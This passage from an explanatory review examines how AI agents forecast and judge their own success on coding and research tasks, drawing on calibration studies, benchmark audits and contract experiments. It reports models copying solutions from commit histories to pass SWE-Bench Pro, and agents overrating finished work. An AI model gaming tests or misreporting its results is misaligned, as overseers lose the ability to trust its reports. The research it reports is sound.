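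Kaddour's reviewers all worked in new conversations, so they should have avoided this bias, yet their AUROCs were close to 0.5. The AUROC in Khullar and colleagues' experiment was 0.99, most likely because the failing patches there were worse. The models in that experiment wrote their patches in one attempt, without running any code. Kaddour's agents, working on SWE-Bench Pro, could run tests and revise for up to 15 minutes, which probably removed the mistakes that a reader would spot. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

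Agents also usually overrate their own long runs, though not always. In informal tests from August 2026, researchers asked commercial coding agents to score their work on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. The score, from 0 to 100, estimates the grade the work will get, not the probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to add the score at the end of the same reply as the work. They overrated themselves by 20% on average, and their scores were only weakly related to how well each run had gone.

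The researchers then tried newer models and asked for the estimates in a separate message after the work was finished. GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to several runs that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10%. For example, it gave 86% to each of two runs that had earned 99.5% and 96.7%.

Opus 5's average grade was 96.8%, so its average estimate could be at most about 3 points too high but nearly 97 points too low, and almost any doubt shows up as underestimation. On one task, both models estimated about 70% but earned only 7% and 14.5%. Opus 5 may therefore be hesitant about good work without being any better at recognising bad work.

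### Choosing among finished attempts

A reviewer may be more useful for comparing several attempts at one task than for estimating the probability that a single attempt succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues tested this on terminal tasks. They took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and had three models score every attempt from 0 to 1. They then selected the attempt with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

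The reviewers had more information than those who saw only a patch. They read the task and the log of the attempt, including every command and its output, but not the agent's private reasoning. If a log was too long, they saw its beginning and a longer part of its end. The instructions in their prompt were to be strict, to judge only from evidence in the log and not to trust the agent's own claims of success.

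| Reviewer | TBLite: chosen attempt passes | Terminal-Bench 2.1: chosen attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

All three reviewers did better than chance, and GLM-5.2, the large model, did best. On TBLite, 85% of the tasks had at least one passing attempt. GLM-5.2 found a passing attempt on about three-quarters of those tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B on just under two-thirds. GLM-5.2 was also the best reviewer when the attempts came from Tmax-9B or GLM-5.2 itself.

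Even with the best reviewer, the small model's 32 attempts gave a lower success rate than one attempt by the large model, which solves 72.8% of the TBLite tasks and 62.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks on the first try.

A small model can badly misjudge its own finished work. On the mlflow-register task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, but when it reviewed them it rated 31 as successes. Its forecast before starting, 18%, was much closer to its actual success rate. The attempt it picked after reviewing all 32 passed 3% of the time, no better than a random choice. GLM-5.2 read the same 32 logs and picked the one successful attempt every time.

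Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, separated the review from the patch more fully. An agent reads the repository as it was before the change and writes a list of yes-or-no requirements, each weighted from 1 to 3. A second model, which cannot open the repository, then checks each patch against the list. The score is the weighted share of requirements the patch meets. Writing the list costs $0.25 for a typical task, and checking a patch costs about half a cent.

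Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches from fifteen coding systems on SWE-bench Verified. On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the average AUROC was 0.826. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.51 to 0.58 for the reviewers on SWE-Bench Pro. Gerek and colleagues compared patches only with others for the same task, which Hathidara recommends because it removes any credit for recognising easy tasks. Their test was easier in other ways. Fifteen systems probably produced some plainly poor patches, and the length of each list depended on the size of the real fix, which is unknown for a new task. They also tuned the prompt for writing the lists on the benchmark's results, although the AUROC was just as high on tasks they had not used for tuning.

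The score is not a probability that the patch will pass, so it cannot be overconfident in the usual sense. But the method should protect against anchoring, because the agent decides what a good solution must do before any patch exists. This could explain the good result, but so could breaking one large judgement into many small ones.

### Why web answers seem easier to judge than patches

At the last step of a run, the confidence of web-research agents had an average AUROC of 0.85, while the AUROC for patch reviewers on SWE-Bench Pro was close to chance. No experiment has tested why they differ, so the explanations here are conjectures.

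The most plausible explanation is that a web-research agent can see whether it has found what it was looking for. A BrowseComp question lists several clues, and the right answer fits all of them. An agent has good reason for confidence if it has opened a page matching every clue, and good reason for doubt if it has run out of searches without finding one. *Last Step Matters* found that confidence rose at the end of correct runs and fell slightly at the end of incorrect ones, which fits this explanation. A coding agent, by contrast, nearly always ends with a patch that looks like a solution, and it can't see the tests that decide the outcome. Suvarna and colleagues found that checks too weak to establish that a solution worked were among the most common faults in failed terminal runs, for both large and small models.

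Web agents also produce wrong answers that look well supported, so the contrast is only partial. Lee and colleagues found that many failures on their Korean questions came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

Searching the web doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The search agents of Xu and colleagues had an average AUROC of only 0.55 for confidence in their finished answers, and the same model had 0.58 before training. These agents were much smaller than the models in *Last Step Matters*, and they searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web. So the model's ability and the type of question must matter as well as the kind of work.

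The forecasters also had different information. The web-research agents judged their own runs and had seen every page they opened, while the patch reviewers saw only the result. This probably accounts for some but not all of the difference. The coding agents that Barkan and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified had also seen their whole run, yet most showed no significant improvement in ranking their work from start to end.

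Faulty grading can also make reviewers look worse than they are. Gerek and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found tests that reject valid solutions because they require details that are missing from the issue. A reviewer that correctly approves such a patch is counted as wrong. But the effect is limited. Suppose a reviewer's AUROC would be 0.85 with perfect grading, and a fifth of the patches marked as failures are correct. Its measured AUROC would be 0.78. It would fall to 0.55 only if six of every seven patches marked as failures were correct.

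## Why the forecasts run high

Faulty grading may also account for part of the overconfidence gap. If the tests reject a correct patch, the agent's measured success rate comes out too low, and a forecast that was right about the patch counts as too high.

### What faulty tests could explain

OpenAI audited both of the SWE-bench collections used in these experiments. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named get_annotation,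 a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. o3 reliably solved the tasks outside the audit, so their tests evidently accept correct work. Faulty tests could therefore have lowered the success rates in Barkan and colleagues' experiment by roughly 16 points at most. Contamination, by contrast, raises success rates and so hides some overconfidence, because models can pass tasks from memory. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

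The second audit matters more here because the largest gaps come from SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and a panel of software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

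In the worst case, 30 of Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks were broken, and each agent failed all 30 despite submitting correct patches.

| Model | Base rate: measured | Worst case | Gap in advance: measured | Worst case | Gap for finished patches: measured | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 65% | +35 | +5 | +38 | +8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 52% | +77 | +47 | +55 | +25 |
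| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 57% | +37 | +7 | +34 | +4 |

Most of the gap would vanish for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude, while Gemini would still overestimate its chances by 47 points before starting.

The true effect must be much smaller. The worst case assumes that GPT-5.2-Codex writes a correct patch for all 30 broken tasks but for only 35 of the 70 sound ones, and there is no apparent reason it would do better where the tests are bad. Some broken tasks also favour the agent, because their tests have low coverage and let incomplete fixes pass. This is one of OpenAI's four categories, and the investigator agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in it, the engineers 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks posted on the forum LessWrong, lists lenient tests as a leading fault. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always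 supply one.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose the agent writes correct patches at the same rate $q$ on all tasks, that strict tests reject every correct patch, and that $L$ lenient tasks accept anything. With 70 sound tasks,

$$\text{measured successes} = 70q + L$$

If five of the 30 broken tasks are lenient, the corrected success rates are 43% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 24% for Gemini and 31% for Claude. The gaps between these rates and the forecasts made before the attempt are then 27, 75 and 33 points, down from 35, 77 and 37. If nine are lenient, as estimated from the engineers' figure, the corrected rates are 37%, 19% and 26%, and the gaps are close to the uncorrected ones. Both calculations overstate the tests' errors, because strict tests still accept some correct patches and lenient tests still reject some bad ones.

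Later results on the benchmark also show that models can often pass broken tasks. OpenAI notes that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% must have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks by the agents' count, or 42% by the engineers' count. Some of those passes were probably false. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

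Agents are also overconfident on tasks that are graded differently. Terminal tasks have their own test suites, and web-research questions have short reference answers, but Qwen3.5-9B on terminal tasks and the web-research agents in *Last Step Matters* were both overconfident by more than 30 points. Faulty tests can explain some of the overconfidence on SWE-Bench Pro, but not most of it.

### Information the model does not state

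One possibility is that a model has better information about its chances than it uses in its forecast. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. If a simple probe can predict success from the activations, they contain that information even if the model's forecast doesn't reflect it.

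Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built such a probe for six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of a question, before the model had written any of its answer. Then they let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. The probe is a direction in the space of activations, the average for questions answered correctly minus the average for questions answered wrongly:

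$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the activation for a new question and $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. A higher score means the activation is more similar to those that came before correct answers.

They trained the probe only on trivia questions but also tested it on five other sets. For comparison, they asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 100% and trained an "assessor", a separate classifier whose only input is the question text. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

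| Questions | Stated confidence | Assessor (question text only) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The probe beat the stated confidence in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The assessor did as well as the probe on trivia, so the trivia result alone could reflect how hard a question is for any model. The probe beat the assessor on the other factual sets and on arithmetic, which suggests that it picks up something specific to each model.

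The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the probe learned from thousands of marked answers while the models stated their confidence without any feedback. But a probe trained on only 160 examples worked well, and one trained on 2,560 did as well as one trained on the full set.

The probe failed on GSM8K, where its average AUROC was 0.56 and no other method did much better. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.50 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.60. GSM8K's word problems take several steps of reasoning, and the probe is applied before the model has done any of them. Of the six datasets, GSM8K most resembles an agent's task, so the result gives little reason to expect a probe to forecast the outcome of a long coding run before it starts.

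Probes that read activations during the run may give better forecasts. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two methods of predicting success on interactive Bash, SQL and Python tasks. One reads the activations at the points where the agent chooses an action, and the other summarises how the activations change over the trajectory. Both outperformed baselines that use only the generated output, though the largest model had 14 billion parameters. Hathidara found that training on outcomes made an agent's stated confidence better at indicating which tasks it would fail, so a model can access at least some of the information its forecasts otherwise lack.

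The probe yields a ranking but no probability, so it can't explain why the forecasts are too high. Unused information explains why they separate successes from failures so poorly, but the high level must have another cause.

### What training rewards

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model inherits this preference.

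Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added random confidence scores to answers from a standard test set and checked how reward models rated them. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently rated the copy with a score of 7 to 10 above the copy with a score of 0 to 3, for both good and bad answers. A model trained on such rewards would learn to report high confidence whether or not its answer is right.

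They also compared two language models with their versions from before preference training, asking each for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every answer to a set of common-sense questions. The scores were concentrated at the top of the scale after the training and more widely spread before it.

The effect on calibration was less clear. After RLHF, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests for Llama3-8B but rose in most for Mistral-7B. Llama3-8B's average accuracy also improved from 55% to 59%, which by itself reduces the error. If the model's confidence was always too high, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, so RLHF raised its confidence only from about 94% to 95%. The model was already extremely overconfident before RLHF. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also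 cites studies that found overconfidence both in pretrained models and in models after reinforcement learning. RLHF may keep stated confidence high, but the overconfidence in these models did not begin with it.

The other explanation based on training is pass/fail grading. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most evaluations give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates.

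Coding benchmarks graded pass/fail also reward attempting every task. Suppose an agent would complete 30 of 100 tasks if it attempted them all, and 20 if it declined the 50 that look hardest. Under pass/fail grading, attempting everything scores 30 and declining half scores 20. If the benchmark also subtracts one point for each failure, attempting everything scores 30 − 70 = −40 and declining half scores 20 − 30 = −10. More generally, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for each failure makes an attempt worthwhile only when the chance of success is above $t$.

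This explains why models attempt tasks that they are likely to fail. It does not yet explain why they state high probabilities, because a model could attempt everything and still report that its chance is 20%. Tan and colleagues supply the missing step. They write the expected reward for stating a confidence $c$, when the true chance of being right is $p$, as

$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

where $f$ is the reward for a correct answer and $g$ the reward for a wrong one. With pass/fail rewards, $f$ is always 1 and $g$ is always 0, so the expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence the model states. A model that reports 99% when its chance is 20% loses nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses rewards of this kind.

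By the same formula, pass/fail rewards don't constrain the stated number, so they can't by themselves explain why forecasts run high rather than low. The upward bias could come from a preference for confident answers, like the one Leng and colleagues found in reward models. It could also come from a habit learned from text in which people who offer a solution usually vouch for it, though this is a conjecture without a direct test.

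A good test of whether training for success inflates forecasts would compare one agent's forecasts before and after training on long tasks. The closest available comparison is between Qwen3.5-9B and its offshoot Tmax-9B, which solved more terminal tasks but forecast less success. Training did not inflate that model's forecasts, but one pair of models can't show whether this holds for others.

### Whose ability the forecast describes

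Overconfidence also arises when forecasts stay near the same value while success rates vary. Such forecasts are too high on average if most tasks are hard. They would be too low on easy tasks, as Claude Opus 5's estimates usually were on ProgramBench.

In the terminal experiments of Suvarna and colleagues, forecasts reflected the difficulty of the benchmark better than they reflected differences in ability between models. From the easier benchmark to the harder one, each model's mean forecast fell by 80% to 90% of the drop in its success rate. But different models made similar forecasts despite very different success rates, and on the easier benchmark the weakest model forecast more success than the middle one did.

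These models seem to have judged the relative difficulty of the two benchmarks fairly well, but not their own ability. That is plausible for a forecaster that sees only the task instruction, which contains clues to the task's difficulty but no information about the model reading it. A model's training data also mostly describe what people and earlier systems could do.

Forecasts also respond less to difficulty within a benchmark, as the low AUROCs on SWE-Bench Pro showed. Agents may find it easier to judge the average difficulty of a benchmark than the difficulty of one task, which can depend on a single unopened file.

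### Do weaker models overestimate more?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves the most. The usual explanation is that judging a performance takes the same skill as producing it. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested for the same pattern in six language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages.

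The researchers measured absolute confidence by having the model give a confidence score from 0 to 1 with each answer. They measured relative confidence by having it choose which of two questions it was surer of, then used a rating system like the one for chess players to turn these choices into a score for each question. The weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was close to its results. The same model also overestimated itself more in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript.

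The paper's statistics are hard to interpret and don't establish the plotted pattern, though it may be real. The main tables report how a quantity labelled "AC − RC", apparently absolute minus relative confidence, varies with true performance. The correlations are positive (0.775 by rank), and the accompanying text describes them as showing more overestimation in stronger models, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The tables also give identical correlations and p-values for the comparisons across languages and across models. A p-value of 0.00000002 is plausible for 37 languages, but with six models the p-value cannot fall below about 0.003, even if the two rankings agree perfectly.

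The relative scores also don't show how many questions the model predicts it will get right, because they come from comparisons that show only which questions it is more confident about. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with accuracy. This rescaling alone can make a strong model look underconfident and a weak one overconfident.

Even if weaker models consistently overestimated themselves more, this would not show that they have less insight into their own ability. Suppose four models all forecast 75% on every task and succeed on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of them. The gaps between forecast and success rate are +55, +35, +15 and −5 points. The weakest model overestimates itself the most and the strongest underestimates itself, although all four are equally unable to judge their own ability. The same arithmetic shrinks the gap when a model improves on a fixed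 set of tasks.

Chance adds to the effect, because some models or languages rank at the bottom partly through bad luck on the questions, and forecasts that matched their true ability will then look too high. The paper acknowledges that the effect may be purely statistical, like regression to the mean, but does not settle the question.

The two accounts make different predictions. If weaker models are worse at judging themselves, they should also be worse at telling their successes from their failures, so AUROC should rise with ability. If forecasts are merely uniform, a strong model should show the same gap as a weak one on tasks hard enough to lower its success rate to the weak model's level. To remove the effect of luck, an experimenter could rank the models on half the attempts and measure the gaps on the other half.

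Existing results favour the statistical account, though weakly. Of the three model families that Barkan and colleagues tested, only Claude had an AUROC that rose with capability. In the terminal experiments, GLM-5.2 solved 62% of the harder benchmark and Tmax-9B solved 55% of the easier one. Both forecast 77%, so two models of very different size had similar gaps, of 15 and 22 points, when their success rates were close. However, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro was only 5 points lower than Claude's, but its mean forecast was 35 points higher. Neither low ability nor a forecast shared by all models explains that difference, which seems specific to the individual model.

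### Does the number reflect a belief?

All these explanations assume that the stated probability reflects something like a belief, even if a mistaken one, and there are reasons to doubt this.

A model that says it is "95%" confident may be using a conventional phrase, much as people say they are "99% sure", rather than reporting a belief about the task's difficulty. Such a belief should vary with the task. In the probe study, however, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on four of the six question sets, as it would if the model gave nearly every question the same number. Its activations ranked the same questions with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.80. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models' stated confidences cluster on a few values, which are the same for correct and incorrect answers, even after training for calibration.

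Forecasts also depend on how the request is worded. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs, all three lowered their estimates for the same patches. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad patches, which is what a change of tone would produce. Even Gemini's average estimate fell from 99% before the work to 62% in this review, so it could evidently give lower estimates when the request called for doubt.

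The overconfidence gap therefore depends partly on how the question is asked. Asking a model to verify a patch will produce a different gap from asking it to break the patch, even for the same model and the same work, and neither prompt is neutral. A request to verify could raise the estimate, for example, by leading the model to anchor on a plausible patch.

Some evidence points to a usable internal state. A few models in the probe study answered "I don't know" without being invited to, and those questions lay at the low end of the probe's scale, below the questions the models attempted and got wrong. The internal signal that predicts failure is thus linked to what the model does, even where the model's stated percentage does not reflect it. A person's beliefs guide actions as well as speech, so if an agent's forecast reflects a belief, it should affect which tasks the agent takes on when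 failure is penalized.

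## Accepting or declining work on the strength of a forecast

Forecasts matter most when failure does harm, because someone then has to decide whether the agent should take on the task. Barkan and colleagues had models make this decision by offering them programming contracts that paid for success and penalized failure. The models' choices show whether they act on the probabilities they state, and how much they lose when those probabilities are too high.

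### The break-even probability

Suppose an agent earns $r$ dollars if it completes a task and loses $c$ dollars if it fails. If its chance of success is $p$, its average profit from accepting is

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,c$$

Declining earns nothing, so accepting pays whenever this amount is above zero, which means whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{r+c}$$

A risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about its average profit, should accept a task when its probability of success exceeds a threshold. When a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, the threshold is 0.5. If a failure costs $4, it rises to 0.8. If a failure wastes only a few cents of computing time, the threshold is close to zero and the agent should try almost any task, which is why restarting a failed web search makes sense.

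A forecast that is too high changes the decision only if the threshold for accepting lies between the true probability and the forecast, so the same overconfidence gap can do harm in one job and none in another. Suppose an agent forecasts a 70% chance of success on a task where the true chance is 30%. If success earns a dollar and failure loses a dollar, the threshold is 0.5, and the agent accepts and loses 40 cents on average. With a threshold of 0.1, accepting is the right decision anyway. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent correctly declines even though its forecast is too high.

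### What good selection earns

An agent's profit over many offers depends on how many of them it could complete and how well it picks those out. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a post that preceded their paper, give the average profit per offer as

$$r f A_s - c\,(1-f)\,A_u$$

where $f$ is the share of offered tasks that the agent can solve, $A_s$ is the share of solvable tasks it accepts, and $A_u$ is the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. If half the tasks are solvable and the stakes are one dollar either way, this is half the difference between $A_s$ and $A_u$.

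| Strategy | Solvable tasks accepted | Unsolvable tasks accepted | Profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Accept half at random | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Decline everything | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Choose with some skill | 80% | 30% | $0.25 |
| Choose perfectly | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |

Under these conditions, accepting fewer tasks helps only if the forecasts distinguish tasks the agent can solve from tasks it cannot. When the agent cannot solve most tasks, however, accepting fewer saves money even if the forecasts do not distinguish them. If 30% of tasks are solvable, accepting everything loses 40 cents per offer and declining everything loses nothing, but an agent that cannot tell the tasks apart can never make a profit.

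The skilled strategy in the table needs an AUROC of about 0.83, if the forecasts for solvable and unsolvable tasks follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.64, the best possible threshold earns about 10 cents per offer.

In the earlier post, Barkan and colleagues took the forecasts that models had made on the Python tasks of BigCodeBench and applied the decision rule themselves, accepting a contract when the forecast was above a threshold. They weighted the tasks so that each model could solve half. GPT-4.1's forecasts were so high that, with a threshold of 0.5, they accepted every contract and made no profit. With a threshold of 0.97, which they chose by looking at the results, the profit was about 10 cents per offer. Llama 3 70B, the least capable model, had the highest profit because it was less overconfident than the others.

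Even the best threshold chosen in hindsight beat chance only when a middling share of the tasks was solvable. To make a profit, an agent must satisfy

$$\frac{A_s}{A_u} > \frac{c\,(1-f)}{r f}$$

At even stakes, the ratio must exceed 1 when half the tasks are solvable, 4 when a fifth are, and 9 when a tenth are. Forecasts that discriminate weakly rarely reach such ratios. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 27% of its SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the forecasts it made before starting had an AUROC of 0.64. Under the bell-curve assumption, its most profitable policy at even stakes of $1 would be to accept about 2% of the tasks, earning an average of a fifth of a cent per offer. Accepting every task would lose an average of 46 cents per offer.

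### Nine contracts in a row

In the main contract experiment, the models themselves decided whether to accept each contract. Barkan and colleagues used only BigCodeBench tasks that either all or none of the models tested by then had solved. They generated all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts and filled each position with a random task of the right kind, without repeating a task within a sequence. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced any task whose solvable or unsolvable label did not match the model's own result.

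With this design, half the contracts at each position are solvable, regardless of which earlier ones were. A run of unsolvable contracts doesn't help predict whether the next one is solvable, so the only useful thing the model can learn from the history is how far to trust its own judgement.

The prompt told the model that it was a software contractor whose goal was to maximize profit, earning $1 for a correct function and paying $1 for an incorrect one. It also warned that some contracts were very challenging, told the model to decline any it was not confident of completing, and explained that failing an accepted contract meant it had been overconfident. Barkan and colleagues gave the same models far less help when they asked only for forecasts.

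For each contract, the model gave its probability of success and then a yes or no, in one short reply. If it accepted, it wrote the function in a single attempt with reasoning switched off, and then learned whether the function had passed every test. If it declined, it did not learn whether it would have succeeded. All earlier offers, decisions, submissions and results stayed in the conversation, along with the running profit.

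### What the models did after failing

The models differed widely in how they responded. Barkan and colleagues use GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as contrasting examples.

| From the first contract to the ninth | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the forecasts | Improved slightly | Did not improve |
| Mean forecast | Hardly changed | Fell somewhat, still far too high |
| Share of contracts accepted | Hardly changed | Fell to about half by the fifth contract |
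| Profit per contract | Stayed near zero | Rose |

Sonnet 3.5 made money without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Its forecasts must already have ranked tasks somewhat usefully, but this had little effect while the model was accepting too many contracts. The following example shows what happens as an agent raises its acceptance threshold, assuming a constant AUROC of 0.70 and bell curves of equal width.

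| Contracts accepted | Solvable tasks accepted | Unsolvable tasks accepted | Profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 92% | $0.03 |
| 75% | 86% | 64% | $0.11 |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | $0.14 |
| 5% | 8% | 2% | $0.03 |

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, though their AUROC rose only slightly. Over the nine contracts, AUROC improved a little for most models but fell for several smaller ones. More capable models tended to learn better, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

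The mean forecast of every model was still above 50% on the ninth contract. That is partly excusable for a model as selective as Sonnet 3.5, because it sees only the results of contracts it accepted. In the example above, an agent that accepts half the contracts succeeds on 64% of those, so its record looks better than the 50% it would score on all the contracts.

GPT-4.1 accepts nearly every contract and fails about four of its first eight. If its true success rate were 80%, four or more failures would happen only about 6% of the time. Eight results are a small sample, but they should have lowered its forecasts noticeably.

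### Whether the choices fit the stated odds

Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model's decisions followed its stated probabilities of success, with the model accepting contracts above some threshold probability and declining those below it. Because a rational agent's threshold can depend on how much money it has, they grouped the contracts by the model's profit at the time of the offer, from −8 to +8 dollars. In each group they found the threshold that best separated the accepted contracts from the declined ones. For all models, nearly all the decisions were consistent with these thresholds.

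The match is more informative for models that declined about half of their contracts than for models that accepted almost all of them. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold of zero, which accepts every contract, matches 95% of its decisions, whatever probabilities it stated. Every model also wrote its probability immediately before its decision, so even those that declined about half may have chosen the answer that fitted the number. Asking for the forecast and the decision in separate conversations would be a stronger test.

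The researchers then used the thresholds to work out how much each model seemed to value money. A utility function $u(w)$ gives the value an agent places on having a profit of $w$ dollars. At its threshold probability $p_T(w)$, the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so the two options must have the same expected utility:

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

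Only the relative sizes of the utilities matter, so one can set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ and calculate the rest step by step. Suppose the threshold is always 0.7. At a profit of zero,

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times u(-1) = 0, \qquad u(-1) = -2.33$$

Losing the first dollar therefore counts 2.33 times as much as winning one. The same equation gives $u(2)=1.43$ at $w=1$, so the second dollar won adds only 0.43, and $u(-2)=-7.78$ at $w=-1$. An agent with this utility function is risk-averse. A risk-neutral agent has a threshold of 0.5 throughout, and each dollar adds the same utility.

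Every model's utility rose with profit, as a rational agent's should, and every model was risk-averse at every level of profit. For most models, risk aversion was roughly constant down to a loss of two dollars and weaker for larger losses. Barkan and colleagues compare this pattern with prospect theory, in which people become more willing to gamble after losing money. They conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities of success, but poor because those probabilities were too high. The earlier abstract, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributes the better results of the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to increased risk aversion.

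A dislike of risk is only one possible explanation for a threshold of 0.7. An agent that has just been told it is overconfident may state 70% and act as though the chance were 50%. The instruction to decline contracts it is not confident about could also produce this threshold. The choices would look the same in each case, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

Taken literally, the example's utility function also implies an absurd preference. If the threshold stayed at 0.7 however much the agent earned, the agent would turn down a coin toss between losing one dollar and winning a million, because all its future winnings together would be worth at most 1.75 units of utility, less than the 2.33 it would lose with its first dollar. The threshold seems more naturally explained by the agent's reluctance to trust its own forecasts. That reluctance would also be good policy if its forecasts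 are 20 points too high, since 0.7 is then exactly the right threshold at even stakes.

Grouping by profit also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model with a loss has usually seen more of its submissions fail than a model with a gain. A change in its threshold may therefore reflect what it has learned about itself rather than how much money it has. The analysis does not separate early contracts from late ones, so it cannot show whether risk aversion grew over the sequence. The ends of the utility curves rest on very few decisions. For example, only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight solvable contracts, so a model could have a profit of eight dollars before its last offer in at most two of them.

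### How close the contracts are to real work

The contracts leave out the 59% of BigCodeBench tasks that some models solved and others failed. An agent can sort the tasks in the contracts by general difficulty alone, but the omitted tasks are where it most needs to know its own abilities.

The test is therefore probably easier than choosing among all the tasks. Suppose an agent earns 14 cents per offer on the contracts in the experiment, but it can solve half of the omitted tasks and its forecasts don't help predict which ones. It would then earn about 6 cents per offer on a random mix of the whole benchmark. The real difference depends on how well the models rank the omitted tasks, which the experiment does not measure.

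The feedback was also unusually good. The model learned the result of each accepted contract immediately, from tests that everyone agreed on, and each mistake cost the same. By contrast, a company that accepts a faulty patch may not find the fault for weeks.

The test was also harder than real work because the models could not reason at length, look at a repository or try out part of a solution before deciding. Barkan and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with multi-step tasks, which would let the models reason.

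### Replaying past results in the prompt

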